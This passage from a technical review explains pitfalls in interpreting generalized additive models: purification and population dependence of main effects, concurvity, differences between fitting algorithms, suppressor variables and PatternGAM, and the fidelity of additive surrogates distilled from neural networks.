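If the features are independent, the slope of b is 1 plus twice the average of a. The slope is zero when a is +1 in a quarter of cases, and negative when a is +1 less often. An analyst could therefore report about the same model that b raises the output, lowers it or has no main effect. A main effect depends on both the model and the population, so a list of contributions that includes pair terms is incomplete unless it names the population.

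This can mislead people who compare two groups. Suppose two hospitals use the same f, but a has a different distribution in each. The purified curves for b will differ, and someone comparing them might think b works differently in the second hospital. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns about using functional ANOVA for such comparisons.

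A GAM without pair terms largely avoids the problem. Changing the population moves its centred curves up or down, but the difference between any two points on a curve stays the same.

Choosing the population can be hard because the true distribution of cases, which Lengerich and colleagues regard as the right choice, has to be estimated from limited data. They try estimating it with equal weights for all cells, with the observed frequencies, and with a mixture of the two. Equal weights give an impossible combination as much influence as a common one. Hooker developed the weighted version partly because common diagnostics can overemphasise regions with very few cases, where a model is extrapolating. Observed frequencies avoid this problem but are noisy for rare combinations.

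### What purification changes in real models

GA2Ms fit the single-feature terms before the pair terms, so purification should have little to move. Lengerich and colleagues checked this on MIMIC-III, a set of intensive care records, with models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Purification hardly changed the GA2M's curve for age, but it substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a blood measurement involved in many interactions. Near a value of 50, the shape of the purified curve also depended on which of the three weightings they used, so a doctor could read the risk differently even though the model was the same.

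The purified curves were sometimes more jagged than the originals. Since purification does not change the predictions, the jaggedness must already have been in the model, spread across the pair terms. A smooth curve in an unpurified GA2M may therefore make the model's response to that feature look smoother than it is.

Ordinary boosted trees with two splits each don't favour main effects, so purification changes them more. Lengerich and colleagues trained such a model on Californian house prices. Before purification, the pair term for latitude and longitude was highest in the Pacific Ocean. Purification moved the separate effects of latitude and longitude into their own curves, and that peak disappeared.

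Purification can also change what an experiment seems to show. An earlier study by Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests, which average many decision trees, can find interactions between genetic variants, and the results looked discouraging. Lengerich and colleagues purified the formulas that had generated the test data and found that the one labelled "interaction only" also had a main effect of 0.5 for each variant. The "synergistic" formula had the same interaction strength but main effects of 1.5. They concluded that the forests were better at finding interactions between variants with strong main effects, which is less discouraging than a general inability to find interactions.

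### Concurvity

Purification starts from a fitted function, so it can't help when the data don't determine which function to fit. In one example from the previous section, a and b had the same value in every case, so 3a, 3b and 2a + b fitted the data equally well. These functions differ on other inputs. For (+1, −1), they give 3, −3 and 1.

The general condition is called concurvity. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, define it as a situation where some function of one feature can be approximated by a sum of functions of the others:

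hi(xi) ≈ Σ hj(xj), summing over the other features j

An analyst can then add any multiple of hi to feature i's curve and subtract the same multiple of each hj from the other curves. This hardly changes the predictions for the recorded cases, but it can change the curves a lot.

Checking correlations between raw features is not enough to rule out concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where x1 follows a normal distribution around zero and x2 is its absolute value. The two have zero correlation, but a GAM can get x2 exactly by applying the absolute value to x1, so it can predict x2 from either feature or any blend of them. Flexible curves make concurvity more likely because they provide more ways to transform one feature to match others.

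Zhang and colleagues show how little accuracy may reveal about the choice. They use an artificial dataset with seven features and the outcome

Y = 2x1² + x5³ + 2 sin(x6) + noise

x3 is not in this formula, but x5 equals x3² plus a little noise, so x3⁶ is a good substitute for x5³. Neural additive models were trained on different sets of features, with five random starts for each set.

| Features | Test error (root mean square) | Standard deviation over five runs |
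|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| x1, x5 and x6 | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| x1, x3 and x6 | 0.539 | 0.009 |

The noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.5, so all three versions are close to the best possible result. The correct feature set does slightly better than the set with x3, but the gap of 0.011 is about the size of the variation between runs. With real data, where nobody knows the formula, an analyst would have little reason to prefer x5 to x3.

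### Penalising correlated terms

Siems and colleagues propose to reduce concurvity during training. They add a penalty to the prediction error:

penalty = λ × the average of |Corr(fi(xi), fj(xj))| over all pairs of features

The correlation is between the contributions of two features, not their raw values. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If no two contributions are correlated, none of them can equal a sum of the others, so perfect concurvity is impossible.

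They tested the penalty on data where the outcome equalled x1, and x2 had no effect. When the two features were independent, the penalty made almost no difference. When they were identical, models without the penalty spread the effect over both features, while models with it usually put the effect on one, and which one depended on the random start. With a correlation of 0.9, the penalised models were more likely to put the effect on x1.

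Siems and colleagues trained 60 neural additive models on the Californian house prices with the penalty and 60 without it. Without it, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, so a reader would have seen two strong effects where the model had a weak one. With the penalty, both curves were nearly flat, and the importance of most features varied less between runs. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features, stayed almost the same. The penalty raised the average test error from about 0.58 to 0.64, roughly 10%.

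Purification leaves every prediction unchanged, but the penalty produces a different model that predicts somewhat worse. The penalty also steers the model towards one explanation without showing that the explanation is right. Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on what the curves are for.

Zhang and colleagues make two objections to the correlation penalty. First, if two features are identical, the choice between them is arbitrary, so a model that consistently used one would not show that the other was irrelevant. Second, uncorrelated contributions can still depend on each other. They applied the penalty to data from the function min(x1, x2) − 0.1x1 − 0.1x2, where x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9. As the penalty's strength, λ, increased, the correlation between the two contributions fell, but a nonlinear relationship remained, so it was still hard to tell what each feature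 did. They suggest penalising a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships.

An experiment by Siems and colleagues supports this objection. In the absolute-value example, the penalty reduced the correlation between the contributions from 0.92 to −0.03. But x2's contribution still looked roughly like the absolute value of x1's, so anyone who knew x1's contribution could estimate x2's.

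### Different algorithms, different curves

An analyst who makes no deliberate choice of features or penalties still has to choose an algorithm. Earlier comparisons of GAM algorithms focused on accuracy. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) provided the first broad evidence on whether different algorithms learn the same curves.

They used ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice, with between 457 and 284,807 cases. The nine algorithms included the EBM, a GAM built with the boosting software XGBoost, splines, and the fused lasso additive model (FLAM), which penalises jumps and so produces flat stretches. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. These four algorithms averaged between 86.4% and 86.6% across the datasets.

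The models' curves could still contradict each other. On the COMPAS data about rearrests, the spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a variant of the EBM showed almost none, although its accuracy was slightly higher. Predicted risk also rose steeply with length of stay in the spline model but not at all in the FLAM model.

The EBM variant shows how an algorithm can cause such differences. It always picks the feature that reduces the error most, instead of going through the features in turn. This leaves little for weaker features that are correlated with stronger ones. Its flat curve for race describes the model accurately, but it isn't evidence that race is unrelated to the outcome, because other features can carry the same information.

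Ignoring weak features may also worsen predictions for small groups. On the COMPAS data, the variant's prediction loss was 0.5% higher than the normal EBM's overall, but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. That group had only 31 people, so the figure is uncertain. On census income data, the loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

To test which algorithms recover true curves, Chang and colleagues fitted five kinds of GAM to six of the real datasets, treated each fitted model as the truth, and generated new outcomes from it. Each algorithm tended to do best on data that came from its own kind of model. Splines smoothed over real jumps, and tree-based models learned false jumps in the curve for blood pressure. So a jump in an EBM's curve may come from the data or from the model's use of trees.

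Chang and colleagues then scored each algorithm by its worst result over the five kinds of truth, on a scale from 0 for the worst algorithm to 100 for the best. FLAM averaged 54, the XGBoost model 52, the EBM 38 and splines 35. After ranking the algorithms on six criteria and adding up the ranks, they recommended tree-based GAMs, with the EBM narrowly ahead of the XGBoost model.

The evidence for contradictory curves is stronger than the evidence for this ranking. Adding up ranks weights every criterion equally, and the EBM came first partly because one criterion rewards using many features. Its worst-case score for recovering known curves was much closer to that of splines than to those of the leaders. Chang and colleagues did not test the small datasets on which smoothing might help splines, and one of the team, Rich Caruana, had helped develop the EBM.

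### Sets of near-optimal models

An analyst can also examine many good models instead of defending one, which Zhang and colleagues consider the best compromise at present. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for doing this with GAMs whose curves are step functions.

Such a model is a list of numbers, one for each step. If the step positions are fixed, the models whose loss is below a chosen limit, such as 1% above the lowest possible, form a single region without holes or dents. Zhong and colleagues find a large ellipsoid that fits almost entirely inside that region. A computer can then sample models from the ellipsoid, or search it for the model that gives a feature the most or least importance.

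On a diabetes dataset, blood glucose remained important even in the near-optimal model that relied on it least, and it ranked above the other features throughout. This supports a claim about the data much better than one model's curve does, but it applies only to GAMs that are built from these features and fall within the chosen limit for near-optimal models.

Other details were less stable. In MIMIC-II, an earlier set of intensive care records, one model's curve for a measure of how well patients absorb oxygen had a deep drop near 330. Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 near-optimal models. The curve dropped at that point in 7,012 of them and jumped upwards in some of the others. Only about 0.012% of the cases fell in the interval around the drop, so even a huge change there barely affected the loss. The 70% is the share of sampled models with the drop, all counted equally, and not the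 probability that the drop is real.

Chang and colleagues had found a drop at 332 in the same dataset and traced it to missing data. Doctors often skip this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332, so a large group of low-risk patients had exactly that value. An interval with 0.012% of the cases is too small to hold that group, so the two analyses probably prepared the data or placed the steps differently. The disagreement is a reason to check the records before interpreting the drop either way.

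The ellipsoid also lets experts change a model without retraining it. In the diabetes data, the curve for blood pressure jumped at about 60. An expert who believed that the curve should only fall could find the best model with that shape in 0.04 seconds. The edited model predicts about as well as the original, so the expert's belief is consistent with the data, though this does not show that the data support it.

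### Confidence intervals for the curves

The confidence intervals that Fang and colleagues derived for their modified EBM cover only the uncertainty from having collected one sample rather than another. An interval has to be about 1.41 times as wide to cover the result of a second model trained on new data, because both models have sampling error.

The new method's intervals are valuable because the usual method's intervals can contain the true value far less often than they should. Fang and colleagues generated data from known additive functions with 5 to 20 features and calculated 95% intervals for the predictions. Intervals from refitting EBMs on resampled data contained the true value only 29% to 51% of the time. The new method's intervals contained it about 95% of the time, but they were roughly five to seven times as wide. The new method's predictions were also less accurate than the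 standard EBM's in this test.

The theory assumes that the true function is additive and that its curves have no sudden jumps. It covers numerical outcomes with a constant amount of noise, so it does not yet apply to a lender's yes-or-no outcomes. It also does not cover pair terms that share a feature with another term. Those would first need a rule, such as purification, to fix what each term contains.

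The features must also be distinct enough for the algorithm to separate their effects. Even the version of the method with the weakest requirements excludes features that lead to nearly identical smoothing, which strong concurvity can produce. A narrow interval around the curve for x5 would therefore not show that x5 was a better choice than x3. Nor would it account for differences between splines and trees, because the intervals describe repeated use of one procedure.

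### The deployed model and the data

The terms of a particular GAM still describe that model correctly. If a lender deploys the model that uses x3, its predictions depend on x3, and an applicant who changes only x5 will get the same score. The model with x5 would have been just as accurate, but the lender isn't using it. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish between automating decisions, for which one well-defined model may be enough, and understanding the data, for which relying on one set of features is risky.

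This is a good reply to concurvity, to disagreement between algorithms and to the existence of other near-optimal models. All three weaken the inference from "the model uses x3" to "x3 matters in the world", but they don't cast doubt on whether the model uses x3. The reply is less complete for pair terms, because one deployed model can have several correct lists of terms. For these, the lender also has to say how it separated main effects from interactions, and over which population. Statements about the whole function avoid this problem. For example, "moving b from −1 to +1 adds 6 if a is +1 and subtracts 2 if a is −1" is true of f in every population.

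Being able to choose among models also gives the lender some control over its explanations. Out of many models with similar accuracy, it could deploy one in which the curve for a sensitive feature is flat and correlated features reproduce that feature's effect on the predictions. Every list of contributions from that model would be accurate. An auditor could not tell from the deployed model's terms that the lender had other options, and would need the data or the other models to find out.

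## What a term does and does not say about the data

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one model, a set of readable rules, surprisingly predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

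The rule matched the records, even though doctors consider asthma a serious danger to someone with pneumonia. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

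Some invented figures show why the records could not reveal the danger. With ordinary care, 20% of patients with asthma and 12% of the others would die. Intensive care cuts the death rate for patients with asthma to 8%. If all of them get intensive care and nobody else does, the records show death rates of 8% and 12%. No patient with asthma in the records had ordinary care, so a model cannot learn the 20% rate from them. If a hospital sent patients with asthma home because of the 8% rate, they would lose the intensive care that produced it.

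The project's neural networks were its most accurate models and had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but rejected the networks because they couldn't see what similar patterns the networks might have learned. They chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pair terms, and was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care.

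The effects are sizeable. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted a GAM to pneumonia records from 1989. In their model, asthma reduced the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. A 20% reduction in the odds is a contribution of −0.22 in log-odds, which would lower a patient's predicted risk from 10.9%, the overall death rate in the 2015 study, to 8.9%.

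### Repairing the asthma term

The asthma term correctly describes both the model and the records. It is wrong only as a prediction of what would happen to asthma patients if hospitals stopped treating them as urgent. Caruana points out that an insurer setting prices would want to keep the term because it makes predictions of deaths more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to admit would have to change it.

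Because the pattern was in a visible term, doctors could recognise it, work out where it came from and change it without retraining the model. Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. In the invented example, setting it to zero would give patients with asthma the same 12% risk as everyone else, which is still well below 20%. Redrawing the term could get closer, but the records don't contain the right number, so it has to come from medical judgement or other data.

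Test accuracy can't show whether the repair worked. The test patients with asthma received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model that predicts a low risk for them scores better than a corrected one.

If asthma were removed from the data before training, correlated features such as wheezing could take over part of its effect, through the concurvity described in the previous section, and the pattern would be harder to find. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, therefore recommends leaving such features in, letting the model become "as biased as it can be", and editing the terms afterwards.

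All this depends on somebody noticing that a term looks wrong. Asthma stood out because its effect had the wrong sign. If intensive care had cut deaths among asthma patients only to 14%, the term would have shown asthma raising the risk a little, from 12% to 14%. A doctor would probably have accepted that, although it would greatly understate the danger of ordinary care for them.

### Treatment effects and missing values

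Lengerich and colleagues systematically search for traces of treatment. They look for sudden jumps in a GAM's curves, and for places where the predicted risk falls although medical knowledge implies it should rise. For example, in three MIMIC datasets, which cover about three decades of intensive care at one hospital, risk rises as blood sodium climbs above the healthy range but starts to fall at 150 milliequivalents per litre. Patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145.

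In the newest dataset, patients beyond the threshold were more likely to get water and electrolytes. This is consistent with treatment lowering their risk, though other differences between the patients could also explain the lower risk. The jumps need more caution because the method uses tree-based GAMs, which can learn false jumps. Lengerich and colleagues test whether each jump explains the outcomes better than a straight line through the same stretch of the curve. The method would miss a treatment that lowers risk smoothly, without a jump or a reversal.

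Parts of a curve may have no data behind them. In the 2015 pneumonia study, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model's curve still covers that range, so it shows exactly what the model would do with a heart rate of 80, but it is not evidence about patients who have that heart rate.

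### Suppressors

Asthma was at least associated with survival in the records. A model can also need a feature that has no association with the outcome. Such a feature is called a suppressor, a term that *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) traces back to work by Horst and colleagues in 1941. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, study what suppressors do to GAMs. Their basic example is

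x1 = y + d, x2 = d, prediction = x1 − x2

Here y is the target and d is a disturbance that is independent of y. Subtracting x2 removes the disturbance from x1, so the prediction equals y. If y and d are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, there are four equally common cases:

| y | d | x1 | x2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
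| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

When x1 is 0, y can take either value, depending only on x2. Without x2, the best possible predictions have a mean squared error of 0.5 instead of zero. But x2 alone does not help predict y, because y is +1 half the time whether x2 is +1 or −1.

This model is a GAM with the terms f1 = x1 and f2 = −x2. For the input (0, −1), x1 contributes 0 and x2 contributes +1, so all the credit goes to x2, which is unrelated to y. Someone who concluded that y tends to be high when x2 is low would be wrong.

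The covariance between each feature and the prediction shows the difference:

Cov(x1, prediction) = Cov(y + d, y) = Var(y) = 1

Cov(x2, prediction) = Cov(d, y) = 0

Real suppressors are rarely this clear-cut. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting and weather in photographs, which may carry no information about the object in the picture but help a classifier adjust for their effect on the pixels.

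### PatternGAM

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition under which a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the target. This rules out giving importance to an unassociated feature, but it doesn't require giving importance to an associated one, so an explanation that gave every feature zero importance would also satisfy it.

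Clark and colleagues designed PatternGAM to meet this requirement for additive models. It gives each term the score

aᵢ = Cov(fᵢ(xᵢ), g(ŷ)) / Var(g(ŷ))

where ŷ is the model's prediction and g is the link function, so g(ŷ) is the sum of the constant and all the terms. A term scores highly if its contribution tends to rise and fall with that sum. In the example above, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. The scores of all the terms always add up to 1, because the terms themselves add up to g(ŷ) apart from the constant. Ranking terms by the standard deviation of their contributions, a common measure of importance, would give 1.41 for x1 and 1 for x2.

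A score can also be negative. If the second feature is instead x2 = d + 0.2y, it tends to be slightly higher when y is higher. The model 1.25(x1 − x2) then predicts y perfectly, and its curve for x2 slopes downwards even though x2 is positively associated with y. The scores are 1.25 for x1 and −0.25 for x2.

PatternGAM also redraws the curves, because the scores are hard to interpret when the curves have different scales. It fits a separate logistic regression for each feature, with the feature's existing shape function as the only input. The new curve is the old one multiplied by a constant and shifted up or down. A pure suppressor's curve becomes flat, and a curve that runs opposite to its feature's association with the target, like the one for x2 in the second example, flips upside down.

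Clark and colleagues tested PatternGAM on XAI-TRIS, a set of synthetic images in which the informative pixels are known. In the version *EXACT* (2024) describes, images of one class contain a T shape near one corner, and images of the other class contain an L shape near the opposite corner. The background noise is smoothed, so nearby pixels have similar noise. A pixel just outside the shape is therefore a suppressor, because it helps a model estimate the noise inside the shape.

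PatternGAM scored significantly better than popular attribution methods and the usual reading of a GAM on a form of earth mover's distance, which measures how far an explanation's importance would have to move to land on the true shape. Clark and colleagues adapted the measure so that it doesn't penalise an explanation for missing part of the shape. It does count importance outside the shape as an error, even if the model uses those pixels. The result is therefore good evidence that PatternGAM finds informative features, but it doesn't test how well PatternGAM describes the model.

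Clark and colleagues also applied the method to the COMPAS data on rearrests, to separate the information that features carry about rearrest from their use in cancelling noise. In a model of deaths in MIMIC-IV, they pick out three features whose role in the GAM differs from their relationship with death:

| Role | Use in the GAM | Information about death when taken alone |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect cause | Not used | Predictive |
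| Classical suppressor | Used | None |
| Negative suppressor | Used in one direction | Some, in the opposite direction |

Someone who used the GAM's curves as a guide to who dies would overlook the first feature, give too much weight to the second and get the direction of the third wrong.

### Where the association score can fail

PatternGAM compares each term with the model's prediction, not with the actual outcome, so its scores depend on how good the model is. Suppose a penalty on large terms shrinks the model in the first example to x1 − 0.5x2. The prediction is then y + 0.5d, which still contains some of the disturbance. The score for x2 becomes −0.2 instead of zero, although x2 is still uninformative. Haufe and colleagues therefore say that PatternGAM meets the association requirement "under well-defined conditions".

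Interactions cause a different problem. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the approach to single predictions of non-linear models. It gives an example with two independent signals, s1 and s2, and a disturbance, d. The outcome is positive if the signals have the same sign, and the features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d. None of the three features is associated with the outcome by itself, although x1 and x2 carry the signals and x3 only helps to remove the disturbance.

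Testing features one at a time can't distinguish x1 and x2 from x3, but testing pairs can, because x1 and x2 together are associated with the outcome, while x3 paired with either of them is not. Clark and colleagues also provide a way to handle pair terms, which would be essential for data like these.

### Influence on the model and association with the target

Clark and colleagues present suppressors as a reason to doubt that GAMs are intrinsically interpretable. This is a fair criticism of people who read the curves as statements about the data, but the curves are still faithful to the model. If x1 stays at 0 and x2 changes from −1 to +1, the prediction falls from +1 to −1, as the curve shows. An explanation that gave x2 no influence would get this change wrong.

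Tests that change the inputs also show that the model uses x2. Randomly shuffling the values of x2 among the four cases raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2. Wilming and colleagues derive similar results for a more general example and criticise these tests for assigning importance to a suppressor. That objection is right if the question is about the data, but the tests are correct about the model.

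Haufe and colleagues point out that "the model uses x2" is still ambiguous. Changing x2 alone changes the prediction. Changing the disturbance d alters both features, but the x2 term cancels the effect that d has through x1. With y = +1, for example, moving d from −1 to +1 changes the input from (0, −1) to (2, +1), and the prediction stays at +1.

This matters to an auditor of a hiring model. Suppose y is an applicant's ability, x1 is a test score that favours one group, and x2 is the applicant's group. The auditor may ask whether the model gives different predictions for two applicants with the same test score but different groups. That is a question about the model, and the raw term for x2 shows that it does, whereas PatternGAM's zero for x2 would hide the difference.

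The auditor may instead want to know whether one group gets higher predictions on average. That depends on the model's outputs across a population, so the auditor needs the population's data as well as the terms. Here the two averages are equal, because the group term removes the bias in the test. Deleting the term to make the model look neutral would bring the bias back, and one group's predictions would average +1 and the other's −1.

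A scientist looking for new risk factors is asking about the data. Clark and colleagues call hypotheses based on suppressors "a waste of time", and for this purpose a test of association is a sensible filter. But a scientist who wants to measure x1 better would find it useful to know that x2 records the disturbance in it.

Doctors also ask about the data when they check whether a model's patterns make medical sense. To choose a treatment, they need to know what it would change, and an association alone doesn't show that. Asthma really was associated with survival, so requiring terms to match associations in the data gives no reason to remove the dangerous asthma term.

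Haufe and colleagues consider association a necessary condition for finding useful interventions, but an intervention can work without being associated with the outcome. For example, a drug might lower every patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points. Without it, 40% of severe cases and 20% of mild cases would die. Half of all patients are severe cases, and doctors give the drug to three quarters of the severe cases and one quarter of the mild ones. The death rate is then 25% both among patients who get the drug and among those who don't.

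An additive model of the risk that includes severity would correctly show −10 points for the drug, while PatternGAM would show zero. Exact cancellation is unusual, but doctors often give drugs to sicker patients, which can weaken or reverse a drug's association with survival. The raw term is the better guide here because the model has a feature for severity, the only thing that affects both treatment and death. By contrast, the pneumonia model had no feature for the intensive care that made asthma look safe.

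## Fitting an additive model to another model's outputs

The pneumonia GA2M made its own predictions, so its terms were part of the model that doctors wanted to understand. A neural network has no such terms, but an analyst can get curves for it by training a GAM to imitate the network, a technique called distillation. The network is called the teacher, and the GAM is called the student, or additive surrogate.

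1. Choose a set of inputs. They can be recorded cases or invented ones, because distillation needs no labels.
2. Run the teacher on each input and record its output.
3. Fit a GAM to those outputs, making the average squared gap between the two models as small as possible.
4. Measure the gap that remains on inputs the GAM has not seen.

The scale of the outputs matters in step 2. Without its pair term, the lender's EBM is additive in log-odds but not in probability, so an additive surrogate could copy it exactly only on the log-odds scale.

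### The nearest additive function

Call the teacher f. The ideal surrogate is the additive function g that minimises

E[(f(x) − g(x))²]

where the average runs over the population that supplied the inputs. Mathematicians call g the projection of f onto the additive functions.

The leftover, f − g, is all interaction. Like a purified pair term, it must average zero at every value of every feature, because otherwise adding that average to the surrogate's curves would bring g closer to f. No sum of single-feature terms can capture any of the leftover on that population.

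It also follows that the teacher's variance splits into two parts:

Var(f) = Var(g) + E[(f − g)²]

The surrogate's share of the variance in the model's output, R² = Var(g) / Var(f), is a common measure of fidelity. *Bayesian Additive Distribution Regression* (2026) calls it the summary R² and treats a low value as a sign that interactions are important.

For the earlier example f = 2a + b + 2ab, with all four inputs equally common, the nearest additive surrogate is 2a + b. Its variance is 4 + 1 = 5, and the product term adds another 4, so the surrogate explains 5/9 of the variance, or 56%. Its output differs from the teacher's by 2 on every input. When a is −1, it also gets the direction of b's effect wrong, because moving b from −1 to +1 raises the surrogate's output by 2 but lowers the teacher's by 2.

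In practice, fitting also introduces error, because the analyst has a limited number of inputs and the curves have limited flexibility. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network on the function x sin(x) plus noise and then fitted a straight line to the network's outputs. The line explained none of the variance in those outputs. Interaction could not be the cause, because the network had only one input feature, and a flexible curve would have copied it closely. Low fidelity is therefore evidence of interaction only if the surrogate's curves are flexible enough to fit each feature's effect.

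Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, distinguish two things a fidelity score can measure. One is how well an additive model can imitate the original model, which is measured by fitting a surrogate freely to the original model's outputs. The other is how much of the original model's behaviour a given explanation, such as a set of partial dependence curves, conveys. To measure this, they add up the explanation's own curves without refitting them.

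### One teacher, several fidelities

Now suppose the features are still independent but each is +1 in three quarters of cases. The teacher has not changed, but the nearest additive function is now 3a + 2b − 0.5.

| a | b | Teacher | Surrogate, balanced inputs | Surrogate, inputs mostly +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −5.5 |

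Each feature now has a variance of 3/4. The additive part has a variance of 9 × 3/4 + 4 × 3/4 = 9.75, and the interaction has a variance of 4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 2.25. The surrogate therefore explains 9.75/12, or 81%, of the variance in the model's output.

When a is −1, the second surrogate shows b raising the output by 4, which is further from the truth than the first surrogate's 2. Yet a reader who saw only the two percentages would probably trust the second surrogate more. The second surrogate is also off by 4.5 when both features are −1, but this hardly lowers its score because only one case in sixteen is like that. On the balanced inputs, it would explain just 31% of the teacher's variance.

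Correlation can hide an interaction completely. If a and b agree in every sampled case, the teacher's output is always 3a + 2, and a surrogate with that formula has a fidelity of 100%. For the input (+1, −1), the surrogate gives 5 instead of the teacher's −1.

Eshbaugh found similar variation on the Californian house prices, after training a network and its linear surrogate on districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate explained about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions for those districts, 29% for the poorest tenth, and about 65% for the richest tenth. It predicted actual prices worse than the network did in the middle districts but better in the richest tenth, even though it matched the network about equally well in both.

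A percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which population it was measured on. An analyst who can query the teacher may add rare combinations of features to the sample, but the surrogate is then fitted partly to cases that never occur. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that match the teacher on a finite set of cases from those that match it on every possible input. Surrogates of the second kind exist for some models. In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer showed how to turn any random forest or set of boosted trees into one decision tree with identical outputs. An additive surrogate can match its teacher on every input only if the teacher is additive.

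### Does the surrogate follow the teacher or the data?

A surrogate of a good model (the teacher) will resemble a model trained directly on the data, because the teacher's outputs mostly agree with the data. We can tell the two apart only if the teacher is wrong in a known way. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), one of the early studies of additive surrogates, set up such a test.

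They generated 50,000 cases from a formula that adds up functions of eight features, with no interactions, and added two features that have no effect. They trained a large network, with two layers of 512 units, and a small one, with a single layer of eight units. Then they fitted separate tree-based GAMs to the labels and to each network's outputs. The errors below are root mean square errors against the labels.

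| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| GAM trained on the labels | 0.02 |
| Large network | 0.14 |
| Surrogate of the large network | 0.12 |
| Small network | 0.46 |
| Surrogate of the small network | 0.46 |

The first row shows that this kind of GAM can represent the formula almost perfectly. The surrogates had the same form, features and training procedure, but their errors were 6 and 23 times as large. Only the target differed, so the extra error must have come from the networks. The curves also support this. The large network's surrogate missed some of the finer bends in the true curves, and the small network's surrogate had curves that differed visibly from both the true ones and the large network's.

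The slight improvement from 0.14 to 0.12 has a simple explanation. Networks combine all their features in every layer, so they tend to learn small interactions even where the data have none, and an additive surrogate can't copy those. If the surrogate is the nearest additive function to the network, the squared errors add up like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

0.14² ≈ 0.12² + 0.07²

On that assumption, the surrogate was about 0.07 away from the network and 0.12 away from the data. The 0.07 is approximate because of rounding, but the surrogate was still closer to the network than to the data.

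A surrogate meant to explain its teacher should reproduce the teacher's mistakes, but this makes it a bad choice for learning about the data. On medical insurance data, Eshbaugh's network explained 87% of the variance in costs, and a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%. A linear surrogate matched the network with a fidelity of 92% but explained only 67% of the variance in costs. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same cases, they differ by exactly the linear pattern in the network's errors, which the surrogate reproduces.

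### What accuracy reveals about fidelity

Tan and colleagues then compared surrogates of networks trained on five real datasets. Bikeshare records the number of bicycles rented, and Loan contains risk scores from an online lender. The other three have yes-or-no outcomes, and scores on them use the same ranking measure, in per cent, as the earlier comparison of GAM algorithms.

| Dataset | Better scores are | Network | Additive surrogate | Surrogate with pairs | Decision-tree surrogate |
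|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikeshare | Lower | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loan | Lower | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.66 |
| Magic | Higher | 94.1 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Pneumonia | Higher | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| FICO credit data | Higher | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 78.2 |

The additive surrogate of the Bikeshare network had more than twice the network's error, and adding terms for pairs of features removed over half of that gap. Commuting is a likely cause, because demand at five in the afternoon depends on whether it is a working day, and separate curves for the hour and the day cannot express that.

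These scores measure accuracy, since they compare each surrogate with the original labels rather than the network's outputs. Root-mean-square errors still put limits on fidelity, because they behave like distances. On Bikeshare, the network is 0.38 from the labels and the additive surrogate is 0.98 from them, so the two models must be between 0.60 and 1.36 apart, and the surrogate definitely missed a lot of what the network did. The surrogate with pairs must be between 0.22 and 0.98 from the network. The pairs almost certainly brought the surrogate closer to the network, but the table alone doesn't prove it because the two ranges overlap.

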